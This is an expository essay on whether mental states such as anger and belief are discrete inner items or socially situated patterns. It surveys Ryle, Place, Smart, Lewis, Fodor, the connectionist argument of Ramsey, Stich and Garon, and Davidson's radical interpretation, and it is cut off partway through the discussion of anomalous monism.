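# Do mental states have sharp boundaries? Discrete inner states and socially situated patterns

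## What it would mean for a mental state to have boundaries

Philosophers of mind disagree about what beliefs, desires and emotions are. On one view, each is a distinct item inside a person that begins, lasts for a while and helps cause what the person does. On a rival view, someone who calls a friend angry picks out a pattern in how the friend acts, feels and talks, and this pattern counts as one thing only because people have learned to make sense of one another in such terms. The dispute took its present form in the middle of the twentieth century. The American philosopher Naomi Scheman has argued for a version of the second view since at least 1983, and in the 2020s philosophers have extended the dispute to artificial systems that use language.

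Suppose Ann has been angry with Ben for a month because he repeated at a dinner something she had told him in confidence. She lies awake composing speeches. She is short with him on the phone, and her jaw tightens when anyone praises him. On some days, though, she forgets the matter altogether. She has told her sister she is not angry, only disappointed.

### Four questions about one anger

Whether Ann's anger has sharp boundaries sounds like a single question. It is at least four, and the same person can answer them differently.

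Ann's mental states can be counted in more than one way. She may have one anger that has lasted thirty days, or a new one each time she thinks of the dinner. Her hurt and her wish for an apology may be parts of the anger or separate states. Philosophers distinguish occurrent states, which are going on in someone's mind at the moment, from standing states, which a person can have even while asleep. If Ann is still angry while she fills in a tax form, having not thought of Ben since breakfast, her anger is a standing state. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, argues that only occurrent states are mental without qualification, and that standing states count as mental only because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thought. On this view, Ann has had many short angers over the month, with a readiness to be angry in between, whereas someone who thinks standing states are fully mental can count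 just one anger.

It is hard to state a rule that would sort all the bodily events connected with Ann's anger into its parts, causes and effects. The activity in her brain when she hears Ben's name is a strong candidate for a part. Her tight jaw is a weaker one, and the headache after a bad night looks more like an effect.

The question of whether Ann's anger lies wholly inside her can be about where the anger is or about what makes it anger. A coin can lie wholly inside a pocket, but the metal disc is a coin only because of laws and habits of exchange outside the pocket. Ann's anger might be in her head in the same way. Theorists of emotion also disagree about this. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett identifies emotions with social objects, while *What Emotions Really Are* sets out a revised version of her theory in which the basis of an emotion lies entirely in the brain of the person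 who has it.

Philosophers disagree even about where a mental state is located. Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. They concluded that the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs. If Ann kept a diary of Ben's offences and reread it whenever her temper cooled, similar reasoning might imply that part of her anger was in the diary. Gertler resists Clark and Chalmers's conclusion, arguing that the notebook affects what Otto does only through what he comes to think when he reads it.

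There may not always be a yes or no answer to whether someone is angry. In the fifth week, Ann laughs at one of Ben's jokes and is then slightly annoyed that she laughed. If her sister asks that evening whether Ann is still angry, there may be no fact that makes "yes" right and "no" wrong, and knowing more about Ann might not settle the question.

### Fuzzy edges and physical things

Anger could lack clear edges and still be a physical thing, just as a cloud can. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, describes a single cloud in a blue sky. Its boundary looks sharp from the ground, but up close the droplets gradually thin out. Many different surfaces would serve equally well as its edge, each enclosing a slightly different collection of droplets. If every such collection is a cloud, the sky holds many clouds, and if none is, it holds no cloud, but in fact it holds exactly one. Peter Unger,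 who posed the puzzle in 1980, concluded that there are no clouds, but few philosophers agree. Most hold that there is clearly one cloud, even though it is unclear which droplets are part of it, and nobody doubts that it is physical.

Other examples separate the questions further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* uses Lewis's example of a house with an attached garage. It is uncertain whether the garage is part of the house, but there is exactly one house. The entry also uses W. V. O. Quine's example of a mountain with two peaks that on closer inspection might be two mountains. In that case the number of mountains is uncertain, although it is certainly not three.

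Ann's anger may be more like the house than the cloud, because the candidates for being her anger differ greatly, while the candidates for being the cloud differ by only a few droplets. One candidate for her anger is a pattern of brain activity, and another is that pattern together with a month of bad sleep and curt phone calls. Lewis suggested that people ordinarily count things as one when they are almost identical. This rule gives one cloud but not one house, because the house with the garage differs too much from the house without it. Dan López de Sa prefers a rule he finds elsewhere in Lewis, that people count things as two only if they do not overlap. That rule gives one house, and it would let someone say that Ann has one anger even though its extent is unsettled.

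So fuzziness alone is no argument against treating anger as a physical item. But the comparison with clouds is limited, because a cloud's droplets are already together in one patch of sky before anybody counts them. The two sides disagree about whether anything similar connects the brain activity, the sleeplessness and the speeches, apart from people calling them all "anger".

### Physical without being a physical item

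An *intentional state* is a mental state that is about something, such as Ann's belief that Ben broke his word, which is about Ben. (The term has no special connection with intending to do things.) A *particular* is a single item that one can count, date and refer to again, such as the thunderstorm that hit the town last Friday. A *type* is a kind of state, and a *token* is one instance of it. If Ann and her sister are both angry with Ben, there are two tokens of one type. People often share types of belief, but sharing a token would be much stranger, and Gertler uses this against Clark and Chalmers. On their view, if Otto and a twin brother relied on the same notebook, they would share one belief token.

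*Physicalism* is the view that everything is physical or is fixed by what is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* explains it with another of Lewis's examples, a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures cannot differ in symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical one.

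Global and local supervenience differ over where the physical difference that must accompany a mental difference may lie. *Global supervenience* lets it lie anywhere in the world, so a world that matched ours in every physical detail would also contain an Ann who was angry with Ben. *Local supervenience* requires it to lie within the person, so an exact physical copy of Ann would have all of Ann's mental states, wherever the copy lived and whoever its neighbours were.

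*Token identity* is a claim about individual mental states. It implies that Ann's anger this month is the same thing as some physical event or state, presumably one in her nervous system. Type identity is the stronger claim that anger as a kind is a kind of brain state. Many philosophers gave up type identity because different neural processes, in people or in other species, could underlie the same kind of mental state. That objection does not apply to token identity, since Ann's anger could be one sort of neural event and her sister's another.

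Token identity and supervenience are different claims, and neither implies the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit to illustrate supervenience without token identity. Nothing about the court could differ unless something physical differed somewhere, in what people had done, written or built, yet there may be no physical object that *is* the court. Conversely, token identity would hold without supervenience if every particular were physical but some also had mental properties that the physical facts did not determine.

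The court example relies on a restriction to physical objects "in any natural sense". A defender of token identity could group the judges, the building and the files together and call that collection the court. But physics gives no reason to prefer this collection to one that also includes the clerks. Only someone who already understands what courts are for could choose between them. A philosopher might therefore deny, as Scheman does, that mental states are physical particulars, and still accept that the physical facts fix everything. Some of the disagreement is also verbal, because some writers use "physicalism" to mean only the identity theory.

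### The closed-off mind

The idea that a mind is complete in itself, whatever surrounds it, owes a great deal to René Descartes. In the *Meditations* he supposes that an evil demon has produced every appearance of a world, so that there is no sky or earth and he has no body. He would still believe that the sky exists and seem to see light. Farkas, in *The Boundaries of the Mind*, notes that Descartes has not yet claimed that mind and body are separate things, so one can accept this view of the mind without accepting an immaterial soul. The modern version, in which a machine feeds signals to a brain in a vat, involves no soul. Farkas also notes that the demon threatens what Descartes knows about the world, but not, or not in the same way, what he knows about the contents of his own mind.

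On the Cartesian picture, Ann could be exactly as angry as she is now even if Ben did not exist. A demon could have given her the memory of the dinner and of the voice on the phone.

Since the 1970s many philosophers have rejected part of this picture. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid called "water" there is a different compound. Oscar on Earth and his double on the other planet are the same inside, yet their word "water" refers to different stuff. Tyler Burge and others extended the point from words to thoughts, and Burge made the relevant difference social. In one of his cases, two communities use the word "arthritis" slightly differently, so two people who are internally alike refer to different things by it. The resulting view, externalism, is that having certain beliefs requires the right relation to one's surroundings. Internalism is the view that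 such states depend "solely on our intrinsic properties", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) puts it. If externalism is true, local supervenience fails for some mental states, but global supervenience still holds because Putnam's two planets differ physically.

Ann's double on such a planet would be angry with Ben's double, not with Ben. This is hard to deny, but it may not matter much. One well-known compromise gives each state two kinds of content: a narrow content that the doubles share, and a broad content that depends on whom or what they are dealing with. As Farkas presents this compromise, the shared content helps to explain why the doubles act alike, as both Anns do when they hang up early.

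Externalism also doesn't settle whether mental states are separate items that can be counted. An externalist can hold that Ann's anger is a single item in her brain and that it is anger *with Ben* only because of her history with him, just as the disc in the pocket is a coin because of the law. The Cartesian picture doesn't settle this either, since a mind could be closed to the world and still be one continuous stream with no separate states in it.

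### Insulationism and the socially situated view

*Insulationism* is the view that mental states are discrete particulars inside a person (a claim about counting) and that they are what they are whatever the social surroundings (a claim about independence). The literature often treats these claims separately. *Is Psychological Individualism a Piece of Ideology?* (1995), a reply to Scheman, addresses the claim about counting. It takes psychological individualism to be the view that beliefs, emotions and similar states are particulars that a psychological theory can "quantify" over, meaning that the theory can count them among the things that exist, as other theories do electrons or genes. The internalist thesis about content concerns independence. Scheman's own target includes both claims. The Diversity Reading List's summary of Scheman's *Individualism and the Objects of Psychology* (1983)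 describes that target as the thesis that psychological states are intrinsic objects that can exist independently of the person's context.

"Insulationism" is only a descriptive label, with no known originator in this sense. The philosophers it describes usually call themselves realists or representationalists. "Representationalist" fits those who take a belief to be an inner representation that plays a certain role in thought and action, an approach that *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) associates with the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

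In its strongest form, insulationism holds that Ann's anger is something in her that began at the dinner, has kept her awake since, and would still be there if everyone else vanished overnight or if nobody had ever had a word for it. This does not require exact edges. An insulationist can admit that Ann's anger blends into her general bad mood, that on some evenings the question of whether she is angry has no answer, and that she learned the word "anger" from other people. The view has much in its favor. Ann's anger seems to cause things, and causes have to be somewhere. She can also hide it so well that nobody suspects, which would be odd if being angry were a matter of how others saw her.

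A *socially situated* account holds that a mental state counts as one state, and as the state it is, partly because of shared practices of interpretation. Its defenders grant that a great deal happens in Ann's brain and moves her to act. They deny that these events, taken by themselves, divide into those that make up her anger and those that do not. Her sleepless nights, her curtness and even her insistence that she is only disappointed belong together because people understand what a betrayed confidence is and what a friend may resent. The account allows for hidden anger, because people know to expect concealment from the angry. Hidden anger does refute a cruder version, on which Ann's neighbours decide whether she is angry by agreeing that she is. Scheman (2022), in *Against Physicalism*, writes that the phenomena of mental life are "the particulars that they are because they are socially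 meaningful". Scheman still calls them particulars, and on this view one can count angers much as one can count courts or debts.

The original version of that essay, published as *Feminism in philosophy of mind* (2000), opens with a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein: "We talk of processes and states and leave their nature undecided." Wittgenstein thought that this seemingly harmless step already commits people to a particular way of looking at the matter. Once they say that Ann is in a *state*, they assume there is an item whose nature science will one day reveal. An insulationist can answer that people also talked of heredity long before anyone knew about genes, and scientists did eventually find them.

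The difference between the two views is clearest in the case of a physical duplicate. Suppose an exact copy of Ann, with her racing heart and her speeches, came into being by chance on an empty planet where no one had ever made or broken a promise. The insulationist would say that the copy has the same kind of anger as Ann, even if no Ben exists for it to be about. On a thoroughgoing socially situated view, the copy has the same bodily events, but nothing on its planet makes them resentment of a friend. Intuitions about such a remote case are weak evidence for either side. The insulationist would have better evidence if there were reason to think that explaining ordinary behavior, such as Ann hanging up on Ben, requires separate inner causes.

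## The case for discrete inner states, 1949 to 1990

When Ann hangs up on Ben, her sister says Ann did it because she is angry. In the 1940s and 1950s, several influential philosophers in Britain held that such an explanation does not report an inner cause. Defenders of discrete inner states had to answer them first.

### The hidden mechanism

The best-known attack came from Gilbert Ryle. *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) criticized a picture of the mind that he traced mainly to Descartes. In this picture, a person has two parallel histories, a public one of bodily events and a private one of mental events, and words like "hoping" and "intending" stand for episodes in the private history. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and argued that it was a *category mistake*, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees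 the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor expects one more institution, but the University is the way in which all of them are organized.

Ryle thought Descartes had made the same mistake about minds. Galileo's mechanics seemed able to explain everything in space, but Descartes could not accept that human thought was a kind of clockwork, so he supposed that mental words referred to non-mechanical causes. Ryle accepted that mental processes occur, and counted doing long division as one. But he thought that listing minds alongside bodies was like claiming to have bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves.

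Ryle had a further argument, since calling something a category mistake does not show that it is one. If a remark were intelligent because of an unobservable cause behind it, nobody could tell other people's intelligent remarks from their stupid ones. But people could do this before Descartes and still do it in the same way, so the hidden cause cannot be what guides them. Ryle proposed instead that descriptions of someone's mind are about what the person does and would do in various circumstances. On this view, Ann's anger consists in being curt when Ben rings, composing speeches at night, and many other things of this kind. The argument works well against causes that nobody could ever observe, but less well against causes in the brain, because people can often recognize a thing by its effects long before anyone discovers what it is.

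Wittgenstein's objection applies to brain states too. In section 308 of *Philosophical Investigations*, the source of Scheman's epigraph, Wittgenstein (1953) explains how talking of mental "processes and states" can mislead. People already have a definite idea of how to learn more about a process. They look closer at rusting or digestion and find the mechanism, so they expect to do the same with remembering or being angry. When the comparison later fails, they seem forced to deny that there are mental processes, which nobody wants to do. Wittgenstein likened the original way of talking to the decisive move in a conjuring trick, a move the audience thought quite innocent.

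In section 306 he allows that a mental process of remembering has taken place in him, but says that this means no more than "I have just remembered". He rejected the idea that picturing an inner process gives a correct view of how people use the word "remember". His warning about this habit of thought does not prove that a search for inner states must fail. Philosophers who believed in such states could best respond by saying what the states were.

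### From sensations to beliefs

The modern identity theory began with *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), in which the British philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place conceded to Ryle that believing, wanting and intending are dispositions to behave. But some account of inner processes seemed unavoidable to him for sensations, experiences and mental images, and he proposed that these are processes in the brain.

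Most philosophers then thought that logic alone ruled out identifying consciousness with a brain process, because "I am in pain" plainly does not mean that something is happening in my brain. Place answered that "is" can give a definition, as in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", or say what something consists of, as in "his table is an old packing case", which we have to look at the table to find out. He took "consciousness is a brain process" to be a statement of the second kind, like "lightning is a motion of electric charges".

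Two things can be correlated without being the same thing, as the tides and the phases of the moon are. Place's test for identity was whether the scientific account directly explains what ordinary observers report. Electric charges moving through the air explain why people see a flash, so the lightning is the moving charges. The moon affects the tides, but it has no such direct connection with people's measurements of them. By this test, a brain process would be Ann's headache if it explained what she says about her headache.

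In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), J. J. C. Smart wanted the identity theory to be true because he found it "frankly unbelievable" that physics could explain everything except sensations. Sensations would then be what Herbert Feigl called "nomological danglers", attached to the physical world only by peculiar laws of their own. Polger points out in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* that Smart did not invent the identity theory. His achievement was to defend a realist and physicalist view of the mind when behaviorist psychology and ordinary language philosophy were at their height.

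So far nobody had given a reason to think that Ann's belief that Ben broke his word is a state of her brain. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong and David Lewis extended the theory to beliefs and desires in the 1960s. Armstrong defined a mental state as a state of a person that is apt to bring about behavior of a certain kind. Where Ryle saw only a disposition, Armstrong saw the inner state responsible for it, much as one might identify the brittleness of a glass with the bonds between its molecules. Lewis's argument, adapted here from experiences to anger, is short:

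1. What makes a state anger is its causal role, that is, what typically brings it about and what it typically brings about.
2. Some physical state of the nervous system plays that role.
3. So anger is that physical state.

In 1972 Lewis showed how to define many mental terms together. His method is to collect the commonplaces that everybody knows about the mind, such as that betrayal makes people angry and that angry people are curt, and join them into one long sentence, T(m₁, …, mₙ), in which each m names a kind of mental state. Replacing the names with variables gives ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ), which means that there are n states that stand in these relations to one another, to what happens to a person and to what the person does. Anger is whichever state has anger's place in this pattern of relations. This makes everyday psychology a theory about inner states, and the theory would be false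 if nothing in people came close to fitting the pattern. But the formula does not require a separate piece of brain for each role, so one piece might play several.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam compared minds to computers. On his *functionalism*, a system has a mental state because of how it is organized, whatever it is made of, so creatures with very different brains could share the same state. Putnam's early model was a machine table, a list of instructions that fixes, for each state and each input, what the machine does and which state it enters next. Such a machine is in exactly one of its listed states at a time, whereas a person can be angry, hungry and aware that it is Tuesday all at once. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor raised this objection in 1972, and added that the table lists a finite number of states although people seem able to have indefinitely many thoughts. A functionalist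 could therefore accept that the mind is an inner cause and still think of it as one large state, so the theory did not by itself support the view that beliefs are separate states.

Some philosophers still reject the step from dispositions to inner states. Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, defends a view derived from Ryle and Wittgenstein on which a mind is a set of abilities of a whole living creature. Glock distinguishes an ability from its *vehicle*, the physical structure that enables a creature to exercise it, and objects that the identity theory reduces abilities to their vehicles. Armstrong could reply that this is a dispute about which of the two to call the mental state. But the distinction matters for counting mental states, because one structure can sustain many abilities.

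### Acting on one reason out of two

An argument from ordinary explanation seemed to give the case for discrete inner states the support it had lacked. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and a 1963 article by Donald Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raises an arm once we see that the driver is signalling a turn.

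Davidson agreed that reasons do this. For him, the basic kind of reason combines a favorable attitude toward a kind of action with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. But someone can have such a reason and act in line with it without acting *for* that reason. Suppose that when Ben phones, Ann is angry with him and also smells a pan burning in the kitchen. Either would make sense of her hanging up. If she hung up only because of the pan, her anger fitted what she did but had nothing to do with it. The "because" distinguishes this case from one in which she hung up out of anger, and Davidson argued that nobody had a better account of it than that the reason someone acts on causes the action.

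Davidson also answered the standard objection that wants and beliefs cannot be causes because they are states. He replied that people often name states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He added that there is usually an event involved as well, such as Ann noticing the smell. Other critics observed that no reliable laws connect reasons with actions. Davidson pointed out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law about rocks and windows. He thought there must be a law, but that it may describe the events in quite different terms, perhaps those of neurology.

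If Ann can be both angry and worried about the pan when only one of these makes her hang up, they seem to be discrete states with separate effects. A follower of Ryle could try to tell which it was from what else Ann does. If she rings Ben back as soon as the pan is off the heat, it was probably the pan. People do settle such questions this way in practice. But Ann might hang up because of the pan and then, after brooding, decide not to ring back. Her later behavior would be misleading, and it is natural to think that there was already a fact about why she had hung up.

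Still, Davidson's argument shows at most that the two cases have different causal histories. It does not show that Ann's brain holds a separate item for each reason, with one active and the other idle. Davidson later defended a form of token identity, anomalous monism, without making that claim.

### Sentences in the brain

In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later books, Fodor argued that a person who believes something has an inner sentence with the same meaning. On his view, if Ann believes that Ben broke his word, her brain contains a structure that means that Ben broke his word and functions as a belief in her thinking and behavior. If she wants him to apologize, a different structure functions as a desire. These structures are physical and separate from one another, like sentences stored in a computer file, and mental processes operate on their form.

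Fodor's argument from *productivity* starts from the number of thoughts that people can have:

1. People can think an unlimited number of different thoughts, including many that nobody has had before.
2. A brain is finite, so it cannot contain all these thoughts ready-made.
3. The best explanation is that people build thoughts out of a finite stock of parts, using rules that they can apply again and again.
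4. So thoughts have parts and a structure, as sentences do.

Nobody lives long enough to think an unlimited number of thoughts, so the first premise is about what people could do if time and memory did not run out. An argument from *systematicity* avoids this idealization:

1. Anyone who can think that Ann betrayed Ben can also think that Ben betrayed Ann.
2. If each thought were an unstructured whole, it would be a coincidence that the two abilities go together.
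3. It is no coincidence if both thoughts are arrangements of the same parts.
4. So thoughts are made of parts that can occur in other thoughts.

Both are inferences to the best explanation, so a critic can offer a rival explanation. The British philosopher Gareth Evans had proposed in 1982 that having thoughts at all requires something like systematicity. We would hesitate to say a child has the thought that Ann betrayed Ben if the child could not understand the idea that Ben betrayed Ann. If Evans is right, the first premise partly reflects the standards people use in ascribing thoughts. Fodor could answer that something in the child's brain must still enable the child to meet those standards, and that inner sentences would do so.

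The arguments also bear more on which thoughts a person can have than on how the person stores beliefs. Ann believes that Ben has fewer than nine hundred teeth, but it would be strange if her brain had held a sentence with that meaning since they met. Fodor did not think that beliefs like this one need a stored sentence. He held that a belief needs its own inner sentence when it causes something, a view he summed up as "No intentional causation without explicit representation." If Ann acts on her belief that the pan is burning, then on Fodor's view an inner sentence with that meaning helped to move her hand.

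### A network with nowhere to put a belief

The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) then asked, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, what would follow if brains contained no such structures. They agreed with Fodor about what people ordinarily take beliefs to be. They gave the name *propositional modularity* to the view that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help cause other mental states and behavior. A belief is *functionally discrete* if a person can gain it, lose it or act on it separately from other beliefs.

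Their evidence came from things people readily say. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He could not have believed this without knowing a good deal about cars and refrigerators, but a belief can be discrete without standing alone. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. People find it quite possible that she went only to see the assistant, though she would have gone for the e-mail if he had been away. Since she would have gone even without her wish to see him, asking what she would have done without it does not reveal which wish moved her. This makes the case harder than Davidson's for anyone trying to explain "because" by what the person would otherwise have done.

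Most psychological models of memory at the time fitted this conception. In a semantic network, for example, each remembered proposition has its own labelled node, and a modeller can delete one node without changing the others. *Connectionist* models instead consist of many simple connected units, and a learning procedure sets the strengths of the connections, called weights.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small one, Network A, to sort sixteen propositions into ten true ones, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition had a code of sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. In a standard network of this type, the activation of hidden unit *j* is

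hⱼ = f(w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + w₁₆ⱼx₁₆ + bⱼ),

where the *x*'s are the digits of the code, the *w*'s are the weights leading to that unit, *b* is a fixed number called its bias, and *f* squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit combines the four hidden activations in the same way. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 68 weights and 5 biases. The learning procedure, back-propagation, adjusted these numbers until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

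The network has no connection that it uses only for the proposition "Dogs have fur". The code for this proposition turns on input units 1, 2, 7 and 8 for dogs and units 13 to 16 for fur. Units 1 and 2 are on for all sixteen propositions, and units 7 and 8 are on for all six propositions about dogs, including the false ones. Units 13 and 14 also help to code fleas, legs and fins, while units 15 and 16 help to code paws, fleas and gills. Every signal then passes through the same four hidden units. Changing some weights to make the network treat "Dogs have fur" as false would therefore also change its calculations for other propositions. The trained network nevertheless gave the right answers for two propositions that were not in its training, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

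Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the difference would be one extra node. Here the two sets of weights differed in many places, and they argued that it makes no sense to ask which difference represents the added proposition. The example supports this less clearly than they suggest. The code for eggs turns on two input units that are off in all the other propositions, so the eight connections from those units to the hidden layer matter only when the question is about eggs. But those connections do not store the fact by themselves, because the answer also depends on the connections used for fish and on everything beyond the hidden units. With a different code, no connections would matter only for questions about eggs.

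Everyday psychology also assumes that we can generalize about people who believe that dogs have fur, and this assumption is hard to match to the networks. Networks A and B both contain the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists. But these networks need not share any feature of their weights and biases that distinguishes them from networks without that information.

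### If memory worked like that

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory is like Network A, beliefs and desires do not exist. In 1990 they thought it too early to tell whether memory is like that, and they noted that someone who finds it absurd to deny that there are beliefs could use the same conditional as an argument against connectionism. The conditional applies only to networks offered as accounts of thinking itself. A network that merely describes the hardware on which a more traditional system of inner sentences runs is compatible with beliefs and desires.

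Showing that people are wrong about beliefs does not by itself show that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus and Galileo did not show that his planets were unreal. Caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat was made of, did turn out not to exist. According to Ramsey and colleagues, the difference depends on whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to the old item to be identified with it. They admitted that there is no exact measure of this similarity and that the verdict is "a judgment call", but they judged that nothing in Network A is enough like a belief.

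Ramsey and colleagues considered several ways the network might contain discrete beliefs. It might store its propositions separately in some unnoticed way, just as a computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory and still erase that sentence alone. They conceded that they could not rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers in the 2020s have looked for hidden codes of this kind in language models. Another candidate is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives the code for "Dogs have fur". But that pattern lasts only while the network is processing the question, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it.

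The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something more durable, the network's disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied with a story about Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed for the season and the train is no longer running, and infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on what he knew about the hotel, about the train, or both. In Network A, all the dispositions depend on the same weights, so there is no obvious sense in which one could be causally active while another is not.

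### What everyday psychology promises

Jackson and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave a more general answer in a defence of folk psychology that also appeared in 1990. Their main opponents were Paul and Patricia Churchland, who thought that neuroscience might well show that there are no beliefs. Jackson and Pettit started from Lewis's kind of functionalism. When people ascribe beliefs to one another, they assume that something in a person responds to the surroundings and guides action in ways that make sense given what the person wants. Jackson and Pettit argued that the evidence for this assumption is overwhelming, since people constantly use it to predict one another's actions successfully. But the assumption does not require the brain to contain a separate item for each belief. If something as tangled as Network A turns out to fill these roles, that discovery would explain how people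 have beliefs.

Lewis made a similar point in 1994. Brains might store information somewhat as a map does, with no separate part for each of the countless truths it conveys, or in some even less divided way. If so, he suggested, "beliefs" could be a bogus plural, and people would have beliefs in the way they have the blues or the mumps.

Other philosophers have supported the conclusion on different grounds. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares connectionism with quantum physics, which does not count tables and chairs among its basic items but does not imply that they don't exist. Bogdan (2015) argues that everyday psychology is a practice of using and sharing information about other people, with biological and social origins, rather than a theory of the mind's inner design, so it implies nothing about how the mind is built. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*,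 likewise rejects the idea that our everyday understanding of one another is an early scientific theory about inner states that cause actions.

If Jackson and Pettit are right, insulationism loses its claim about counting but can keep its claim about independence. Even if Ann's beliefs are not separate items, whatever plays their roles could still be entirely inside her and not depend on her neighbours.

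The stories about Alice and Clouseau remain difficult for Jackson and Pettit, since Ramsey and colleagues can point out that people seem to expect an answer about which belief or desire was at work. Elsewhere Jackson and Pettit explained how a state can be relevant to an effect without directly producing it. Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule broke the glass, but the boiling ensured that some molecule would. Ann's anger could explain her hanging up in the same way, by ensuring that some process in her brain would lead to it. But her worry about the pan would have ensured this too, so we cannot use the comparison to determine which of them she acted on. Anyone who is sure that there is always a fact about which motive a person acted on still has a reason to believe in separate inner causes. That reason is weaker for someone who thinks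 that Ann's motives, like her anger in the fifth week, may sometimes be unsettled.

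## Mental states as what an interpreter finds, 1970 to 1991

Ann's sister cannot see into Ann's brain, but she can usually tell from what Ann says and does that Ann is angry. Donald Davidson, who had argued in 1963 that reasons are causes, came to think that an account of belief should start from this ability. He asked how one person could work out what another thinks from evidence that anybody could observe. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started from a similar question and gave most weight to prediction. Philosophers call this kind of view *interpretationism*. On this view, to have a belief or desire is to be correctly interpretable as having it.

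### Working out what a stranger believes

Davidson imagined an interpreter who, unlike Ann's sister, does not know the speakers or their language, and has no dictionary. He called this situation *radical interpretation*. In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross summarises the interpreter's evidence as which sentences a speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances. From this the interpreter tries to build a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. For a German speaker, the theory should imply that "Es regnet" is true at a given time if and only if it is raining near the speaker then.

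An interpreter can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what the sentence means. But the interpreter can't find out what it means without knowing what the speaker believes, or find out what the speaker believes without knowing what it means, as *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) describes. Suppose a woman sincerely says "Es regnet" whenever rain is falling. She may mean that it is raining and believe that it is, or she may mean that it is dry and believe, wrongly every time, that it is dry. Both combinations fit everything she has done.

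Davidson responded by holding belief constant. Under his *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things, as the interpreter judges them, and looks for meanings that fit this assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* distinguishes two parts of the principle. Coherence means that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent with one another, and correspondence means that the speaker responds to the same features of the surroundings as the interpreter would.

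The word "charity" suggests kindness, but Davidson thought that interpreters have no alternative. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, an essay of 1970, compares the assignment of beliefs with the measurement of length. Measuring length depends on a rule, where L(x, y) means that x is longer than y:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

Someone who seemed to find three rods that broke this rule would suspect that the test was faulty or that the rods had changed size. If neither explanation worked, it would no longer be clear what "longer" meant. Davidson thought that talk of beliefs similarly depends on their being largely consistent and true. A man can be wrong about what rabbits eat, but if he were wrong about everything to do with rabbits, including what they look like and whether they are alive, there would be no reason to say that his beliefs were about rabbits.

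For the same reason, an interpreter cannot ascribe beliefs one at a time. Suppose a behaviorist proposes that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "yes" when asked. His answer shows this only if he understands English, spoke on purpose, and was replying to the question he heard. Davidson observed that every repair to such a definition adds another mental condition. So the interpreter has to ascribe many beliefs, desires and intentions together, and what each one is about depends on how it relates to the others. The case of Henry, who forgot only that his keys were in the refrigerator, is consistent with this, because an interpreter can drop one belief and keep the rest.

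More than one account of what a person means and believes may fit all the evidence. Suppose Ann tells her sister that she is not angry, only disappointed. One interpreter may conclude that Ann uses "disappointed" as a polite word for being angry, and that what she said was true. Another may take the word in its usual sense and conclude that Ann is mistaken about herself. Both accounts can fit because the interpreters' difference over what she means is offset by their difference over what she believes. Davidson did not find this alarming, since the same air can be described as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius without implying that temperature is unreal.

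### Three premises and a physical conclusion

One might expect a philosopher who starts from interpretation to deny that there are mental items in the brain. But Davidson used his account of interpretation to argue that mental events are physical events. The argument has three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
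3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* illustrates the first premise with rain causing someone to believe it is raining, and a decision to scratch one's head causing an arm to rise. The three premises together look inconsistent because the first two seem to require laws that the third rules out.

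Davidson's solution depends on his view that events are particulars, each of which can have many descriptions. For example, "the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" describe the same event. Causation holds between events however people describe them, but a law applies to an event only under a suitable description.

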